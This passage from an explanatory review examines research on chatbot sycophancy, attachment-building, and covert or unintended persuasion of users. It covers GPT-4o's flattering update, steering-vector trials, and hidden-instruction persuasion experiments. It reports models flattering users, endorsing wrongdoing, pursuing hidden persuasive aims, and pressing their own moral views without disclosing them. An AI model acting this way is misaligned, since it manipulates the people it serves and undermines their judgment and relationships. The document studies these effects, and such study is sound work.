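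OpenAI responded to the complaints. It said feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and tone. Vice described GPT-5.1, released on 12 November 2025, as a return to a more casual and chatty style. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release.

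In less than a year, ChatGPT's main model became more flattering, then cooler, then warmer again. Each change shocked people used to the previous version. The users who complain loudest may influence the default for everyone else, including people who would do better with a model that disagreed with them more often.

### How far a repair carries

Corrective updates can work well by the company's own measures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports on an update from 3 October 2025 meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards support offline. More than 170 mental health experts worked on it. The updated model gave 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard than the 15 August version did.

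If 100 replies in a set of such conversations had fallen short before, 20 to 35 still would, which is a large improvement for a single update. But the percentage measures whether replies met the company's standard, not whether the people who received them felt better or found help. It also covers only conversations about distress, not ordinary quarrels.

Training a model on one kind of conversation may not improve its responses in another. A model that has learned to challenge a delusion about spies may still tell the woman that her friend meant to hurt her. A company therefore needs to test a fix on conversations unlike those used in training, because the model could pass the test that exposed the fault and still show it elsewhere.

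Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct fix, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with two replies, a penalty of 0.405 would exactly cancel the raters' preference, and the model would keep agreeing 30% of the time. They proved that the right penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They have not trained a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

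In emotional support, it is hard to know when a belief is false. Software can check whether someone has the wrong capital for a country, but not whether a friend acted out of spite. Agreeing that someone has good reason to be hurt is often both kind and correct, and if the penalty applied to all agreement, the model might start doubting people who describe real abuse. This is one reason to doubt that sycophancy has a quick fix. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) after the GPT-4o case also thought that fixing it would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

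A company can also change how a chatbot behaves without retraining the model. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt took effect much faster than retraining could have, though tests described in the previous section suggest that instructions often change a model's tone more than its advice. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu says this also angered GPT-4o's supporters. Switching may protect someone in danger, but it also changes who they seem to be talking to when they are most upset.

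### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release gives a new model to a small share of users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of its weekly users in April 2025, about 5 million people would have been exposed to the sycophantic version, rather than potentially hundreds of millions. If the first 1% are chosen at random, the remaining users also serve as a comparison group until everyone has the new model.

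Large chatbots have more than enough users to detect slight effects. For an outcome such as well-being, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations (SD). Detecting a shift of 0.02 SD takes two groups of about 39,000, each less than 1% of those 5 million. Companies mainly lack a suitable outcome to measure. Ratings arrive within seconds, but finding out whether two friends have made up takes weeks and requires asking them.

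After the April failure, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and to offer some models first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The first two promises address what went wrong. Volunteers can give detailed comments, but they are probably more enthusiastic and less distressed than the users most at risk. OpenAI would also need to ask them about more than whether they liked the model.

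Once a model is in general use, a company can watch for changes in its conversations. The study by Sharma and colleagues shows how to do this without researchers reading individual chats. At the rate they found, a sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 1,100 cases of severe reality distortion. If the number rose by a tenth in the next sample of that size, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase. But the cause might be a new model, a change in users or a distressing event in the news. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model during the same week would help identify the cause.

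Monitoring also needs to include what users say outside the chat. Wu argues that companies should use people's experience when they evaluate a model after release, and the #keep4o posts revealed losses that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. But complaints are a one-sided source, because people are much less likely to complain about being told they were right than about losing a model they love.

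Companies can also retire a model in stages. Lai suggests letting users keep an archive, continue with the older model for a time, or carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. Keeping the old model available would soften the loss, but its remaining users, probably the people most attached to it, would still be exposed to any fault it has.

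## What experiments show about effects on feelings and attachment

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update on a small group of users and found that they seemed to like it. Several research teams have run longer trials, asking people after days or weeks how lonely they feel, whether they would miss the chatbot and whether they took its advice. These trials come closest to measuring how a tendency that a model shows across its conversations affects its users.

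### Turning one tendency up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the degree to which a model was relationship-seeking, meaning that it behaved in ways that invite a personal bond, such as using humour, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience and showing investment in the user. They used a steering vector rather than instructions to be warmer or colder, because users can override such instructions in conversation.

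As a model processes text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, v, so that adding it to the activations made the replies more relationship-seeking. A multiplier, λ, set the strength:

steered activations = original activations + λv.

The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as usual at λ = 0, was most relationship-seeking at λ = 1, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that its replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

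In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (emotional and personal matters or British policy debates), and whether the model could draw on the participant's earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

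### Less appeal, more attachment

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations, as most do, will therefore overestimate how much users will value a relationship-seeking model a month later.

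Attachment did not fade in the same way. Separation distress, a weekly measure of how sad people felt when the conversations ended, was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. It also rose over the month with every version, although most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to research on dependence, in which people can keep wanting something they like less than before.

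The table shows average effects on other outcomes, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding model | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
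| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Reliance here means wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. The topic of conversation raised reliance about three times as much as the model's manner did. This is partly expected, since a conversation about a quarrel gives people more to act on than one about tax policy. But it also means that people who bring their feelings to a chatbot may come to rely on it even if the company makes it fairly reserved.

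When the trial ended, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once.

### The dose that attaches people most

Engagement and attachment were highest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it, perhaps because they found emotional displays from a program off-putting. Most testers would probably have passed the λ = 0.5 version as pleasantly friendly, so a safety check only for extreme behaviour would miss the version that people became most attached to.

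Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, so a further rise would bring it closer to the λ at which people become most attached.

The trend matters for correlated influence because it covers many companies. If their models all become friendlier at about the same time, switching chatbots does little to change a person's exposure. But the trend is an average, and users have found some releases, such as GPT-5, colder than the model before.

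### No measurable change in health

Before and after the four weeks, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD). For social health, the difference was 0.04 SD (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10).

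That null result is fairly precise. For this one tendency, over a month of short conversations, the effect on emotional health is probably no more than 0.05 SD, even though the trial compared models that differed more than two versions of a commercial product usually do. That is half the shift earlier sections used to illustrate how far a single model might move its average user. Sycophancy, or years of use, could have larger effects.

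The choice of topic did make a small difference. People who had discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who had discussed politics. In the second trial, people who talked about politics for a month were 0.09 SD better off than people who had only one conversation, while those who talked about their feelings were about the same as the one-conversation group. Emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm, but lacked some benefit of the political ones.

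### Most people say they follow the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 UK participants to have a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and 75.6% of this group said two or three weeks later that they had followed the advice. The rate stayed above 60% even when the problem was severe or the advice had serious consequences.

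The comparison group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests, and 59.5% of them also said they had followed its advice. So a good part of the 75.6% reflects how readily people report taking a chatbot's suggestions about anything. The trial had no group that got advice from a friend or had no conversation, so it can't show how many people would have done the same thing without GPT-4o's advice. If GPT-4o told a thousand people to wait before calling a friend, and 750 later said they had waited, some of them would have waited anyway.

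Discussing a problem did not lead to a lasting improvement in well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, presumably because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about something unpleasant. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which could have been due to chance. People who followed the advice did feel better than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People whose lives are already improving may be more likely to act on suggestions.

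The model influenced what people did, or at least what they said they did, without measurably changing how happy they were. A tendency shared across the model's conversations could therefore change a great many decisions about jobs and relationships without affecting the results of well-being surveys.

### Flattering advice and the willingness to apologise

Sycophancy affects how people see a quarrel more strongly than relationship-seeking affects their health. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy was. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum's users. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

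The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a model over eight turns. A sycophantic version of the model endorsed what the person had done about as often as commercial models did, and another version disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The widths of the confidence intervals imply effects of about 0.6 and 0.26 standard deviations, several times larger than any effect on well-being in the other trials.

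The pattern was the same when another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of their letters, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect, nor did making its tone more mechanical. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants thought the flattering and disapproving models equally objective, so they would have had trouble correcting for the flattery.

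The main weakness is that neither version was neutral. Some of the difference must come from the disapproving version, which may have made people more contrite than a balanced adviser would have. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had trouble creating a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that the missing comparison matters. In a study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral model. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can be true. But the figures of 0.6 and 0.26 SD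 compare being praised with being criticised. The effect of flattery compared with balanced advice may be much smaller.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Over three weeks, participants either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or only answered surveys. All three versions had the same instructions on tone and style. GPT-4o tended to affirm people even without being told to, so the researchers had to pass each of the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove approving language.

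By the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD), though they spent as much time with others as before. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being understood by the chatbot without effort raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (0.18 SD).

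If this is right, the woman whose friend repeated her secret might be a little more disappointed by her next talk with a sister who asks awkward questions, even if the chatbot's advice was sound. But social satisfaction was an exploratory measure in the trial, and the evidence for the explanation is correlational. The researchers also chose topics in which people had done or were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, and flattery probably matters less in conversations about, for example, choosing a birthday present.

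The sycophantic version changed people's moods no more than the other two did over the three weeks, and it had no significant effect on intellectual humility. But when 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Memory and personalisation

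The trials offer only modest support for the idea that a chatbot seems more like a friend and has a stronger influence when it remembers details of a person's life. Participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues clearly noticed when the model had access to earlier chats, but that access had no effect on how much they liked the model or on their health. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

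*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) focused on personalisation. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model for 15–20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the model had no information about them, another was given summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third was given a profile based on a long survey. People felt closer to the model with each session, at much the same rate in all three groups. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than the unpersonalised group, by 0.35 and 0.41 SD. The researchers suggest that a chatbot which already seems to know a person may come across as presumptuous.

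By the fifth day, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Their comfort with asking people also fell, though the group with survey profiles stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. This could be an early sign of people turning away from human advice. The trial had no group that went without AI, so the change could also come from answering questions about chatbots every day for a week. The team designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 SD, so it could have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

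In these trials, most of the change came from talking to the model repeatedly, whatever it knew about the person. This counts against the earlier objection that one model's influence can't be strongly correlated because the model adapts to each user. But five days of summaries are a weak test of personalization, since commercial chatbots can now draw on months of conversations.

### Heavy use and loneliness

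*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, who assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse.

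The first analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had seemed more favourable to voice. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported that voice was associated with better emotional well-being after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. But people chose how long to use it after being assigned to voice or text, so the adjustment compares groups that were not formed at random and loses some of the advantage of a randomised trial.

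The finding about heavy use has the same weakness, because nobody was assigned to use the chatbot more. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and one participant in five goes through a break-up during the study. Half of those people become heavy users, compared with one in ten of everyone else. Then 56% of the heavy users have just had a break-up, compared with 12% of the lighter users, so the heavy users will be lonelier on average. Adjusting for how lonely everyone was at the start would not fix this, because the break-ups came later.

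In the longest study, people also chose for themselves how much to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. They surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

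A study that follows the same people over time can at least show which change came first. The results fit a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become somewhat lonelier, but only answers to the single question support the second step. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also cause both changes at different times. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

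### Trials that found a benefit

Talking with a chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness. Moen (2026) summarises five studies led by Julian De Freitas in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article published by the maker of a wellness app. People felt less lonely after chatting with a companion bot than after watching YouTube videos, and the relief was similar to that from talking with a person. In the longest study, which 922 people completed, those who talked to the chatbot were less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than the chatbot's capability did.

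The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and the researchers measured loneliness right afterwards. Longer trials have been less encouraging. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had people spend two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing a short journal entry. Although the team had designed Sam around research on good relationships, texting it did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting a student. In a 21-day trial, Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health and relationships.

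Of the therapy tools described so far, Kai had the best result, in the Israeli trial from the first section. Moen also cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which conversational agents reduced loneliness by about 0.55 standard deviations, but most of the studies were tiny and at high risk of bias.

Kai's results are consistent with the null results for general assistants. Kai's users were distressed, so they had more room to improve than a cross-section of British adults, and its makers designed it to treat distress. A general assistant might help its most distressed users in the same way, and if so, the benefit would reach all of them at once. But the month-long trials of general assistants found no lasting gain.

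### Averages, subgroups and rare harms

Flattery seems to affect a wide range of people. Cheng and colleagues found that it affected judgment across demographic groups, personalities and levels of familiarity with AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects in their trial were concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. But such checks are much less sensitive than the main comparison, because detecting a difference between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If flattery reduced social satisfaction twice as much in isolated people as in others, a trial of 1,364 people would probably not show it.

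Attachment is less evenly spread. Kirk and colleagues sorted their participants by how their ratings changed over the month. About 45% came to like the model more and to feel sadder about parting from it, while 18% came to like it less and to feel less sad. Another 14% liked it more without becoming more attached. The remaining 23% became more attached while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency, though it is a pattern in ratings and not a diagnosis. They estimated one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional matters instead of politics.

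Phang and colleagues studied more than three million ChatGPT conversations and found that emotional use was also concentrated, with a small number of users accounting for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Moen describes a study of 1,200 Chinese students in which feeling supported by chatbots had a compensating benefit only for those who already had strong support from other people.

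An average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a minority. If a relationship-seeking model lowered the emotional health of one user in fifty by a full SD and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by 0.02 SD, well within the margin of error in the four-week trial. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such cases and found that 6–8% of participants in each group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or got clearly worse, with similar rates whether people had discussed problems or hobbies. But if the trial's nine groups were about equal in size, only about 256 people discussed hobbies, and the trial could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points.

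Trials of this size can't measure the rarest harms. If none of 2,000 participants is seriously harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 670. Researchers also have a duty to prevent the harm they are studying. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model block dangerous replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants, and Kirk and colleagues monitored people throughout. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night during a crisis has neither protection, and is unlikely to sign up for a paid study with a daily limit.

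The trials also compared versions of a single model rather than models from different companies. Kirk and colleagues steered one Llama model, while Luettgau and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o. Randomly assigning people to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for a month would show whether the three shift their users' feelings in the same direction, information required to apply the variance formula.

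Even a much larger trial of this kind would miss effects on people outside it. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would apologise, but did not follow the people who were waiting for an apology. Some effects may also appear only when most of a person's friends use the same model, and a trial that recruits a thousand strangers from across a country could not detect them. After five days, participants in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues were more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot. If everyone in a town changed their minds in this way, people there might stop expecting friends to be available late at night.

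## What experiments show about effects on opinions

Most experiments on whether chatbots change people's minds have been about politics. They cover three kinds of influence. In open persuasion, a model argues for a position in a conversation about that subject. In hidden persuasion, someone has instructed the model to favour a position without the user knowing. In unintended drift, the model favours a position because of its training, without being instructed to.

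A shared tendency would affect opinions through drift, because it appears in ordinary conversations that aren't meant to persuade anyone. There is much less evidence for drift than for open persuasion.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table combines this experiment with a later one on canvassers.

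| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

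The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

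When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) open *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with this episode because it illustrates a common fear that a company could alter a chatbot to steer what millions of people believe. Grok's interruptions were blatant, and the researchers wanted to know what a subtler attempt would achieve in everyday use.

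They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
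- Another 1,106 used the chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Under the confidential instruction, the chatbot was to mention basic income only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, to add only a sentence or two for its side, and to do this at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose the subject to give persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into talk about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it. Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

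The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, from three questions | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

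One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at any point and no clear sign of one building up.

### Why the hidden instruction did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform for all three groups to create more openings. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the hidden-persuasion group, though the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

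A lack of openings explains only part of the result. If the whole effect came from the people who heard the chatbot's argument, their opinions moved by about 0.068 SD. That is twice the average for the group, but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

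The mentions were weak, typically totalling 54 words about basic income in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. Their effect may also have worn off. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to mention basic income within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD, but this group was not formed at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

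People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD), although they used it just as much during the trial. The researchers argue that a company seeking a larger effect would have to argue more openly, which would be easier to detect and drive more users away. They acknowledge that a determined company could go further than they did, for example by training the model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions.

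### When the subject is certain to come up

In July 2026, before the main trial, the researchers ran a side experiment on the same platform in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, so that the topic would come up. They had randomly given 4,423 people either a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health or one instructed to be balanced.

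The hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.168 SD. The effect fell to 0.101 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after about nine, when it was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change was in beliefs about harm, such as whether scientists agree that social media is bad for mental health. Velez and colleagues did not preregister this experiment, and it differs from the main trial in subject, instructions and exposure. Still, the effect was about five times that of the basic income instruction, although the chatbot hid its aim in both. Hidden persuasion can evidently work when people are already talking about the subject.

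### Drift from a model's own leanings

Models from different companies lean the same way on many political questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave 41 models 46 questions from a large survey of American voters, and every model scored on the Democratic side of the study's scale. The lean seems to come mostly from the later stages of training. In three model families, the raw versions were mostly near the political centre, while the versions trained as assistants were well to the left of it.

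Slanted answers do not necessarily change people's opinions. The same researchers had 1,523 Americans discuss gun control, immigration, policing and taxes in three-minute conversations with models chosen for their strong lean on the subject. When the models behaved naturally, people's opinions did not shift detectably towards the model's side (−0.2 percentage points). The result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand to count as meaningful. Telling the models to argue their side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

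*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models about policy or, in the control group, about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade, but about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion resembled those in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens question experts and discuss an issue with one another.

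The two results can both be true because Aldahoul and colleagues looked only for movement towards the model's own position, whereas Hewitt and colleagues counted movement in any direction. People may learn something from a model and change their minds without adopting its politics. The conversations about policy also lasted about ten minutes rather than three, which gave people more time to learn.

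The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they shifted opinions, although users rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. If this holds more widely, models from different companies have a correlated influence on opinions. That influence may be good, since it resembles what happens when people hear from experts and one another.

Less reassuringly, opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to a chatbot, whereas they moved closer together in the deliberative polls. The increase was not significantly larger than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason, because a model that agrees with everyone would push people further apart. Agreement is unlikely to be the only mechanism. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that models also shifted opinions without any instruction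 to persuade, in patterns too complex for simple sycophancy to explain.

Agreement may affect people's confidence more than their position. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind sets of numbers with a chatbot's help. Those who used an unmodified chatbot grew more confident by 5.4 points on average, although individuals varied widely. This chatbot behaved just like one that the researchers had told to supply evidence for the user's guess. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule were shown numbers that contradicted their guess.

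### Writing with an assistant that leans one way

People can also absorb a view while a model helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

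A larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested biased autocomplete on subjects such as the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that, among more than 2,500 participants, those who saw the biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards it. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer like those on commercial chatbots did not protect participants.

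In both studies, the researchers built in the bias, so strictly speaking the studies tested hidden persuasion, not drift. They are still relevant to drift because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out, even an assistant that avoids politics has to choose which framings, examples or arguments to offer. An unintended bias would probably be milder than one designed for an experiment, and its effect presumably smaller.

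The same thing could happen with personal messages. If the woman whose friend repeated her secret asks a chatbot to draft a reply, the draft might start with "I felt betrayed" or "I was surprised". Even if she deletes that sentence, she may come to see the evening that way.

### What may carry over to emotional support

None of these experiments studied people who had come to a chatbot for comfort, so applying their results to emotional support requires inference.

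Chatbots probably don't face the same shortage of openings when people use them to cope emotionally. A chatbot with a hidden political aim has to wait for its subject to come up, which can take a long time. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. People in distress raise the subject themselves and want to talk about it at length. If a model tends to respond to quarrels in a particular way, every conversation about a quarrel is an opening for influence. The experiment on social media is therefore a closer guide than the one on basic income, although the chatbot in the social media experiment was instructed to stop arguing if a user showed signs of distress.

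The chatbot in the main trial also argued against people's views, whereas sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean. People probably resist this less and are less likely to notice it. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when the model argued against their own party. But people who already agree have less room to move. If the woman is already certain that her friend acted out of spite, flattery can hardly change her verdict, but it may make her less willing to hear the friend's side. This would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattered people were less inclined to apologise.

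However, models may not simply agree with people about personal matters. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer. They first made each model choose a side, then asked for help with the same question while claiming to lean one way or the other. Comparing the replies let them separate the effect of the user's view from the effect of the model's own.

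On public policy, three of the six models mostly adopted and amplified the user's view. On moral dilemmas, all six pushed their own side more than four times as hard as they did on policy. When a model argued against the user's position, 85% of its replies did not mention that it had a view of its own. The study tested only models, so it doesn't show whether anyone would be persuaded. But a question about whether to forgive a friend has more in common with a moral dilemma than with tax policy. Pradhan and colleagues found no public test of models' leanings on contested moral advice, though such tests exist for political bias.

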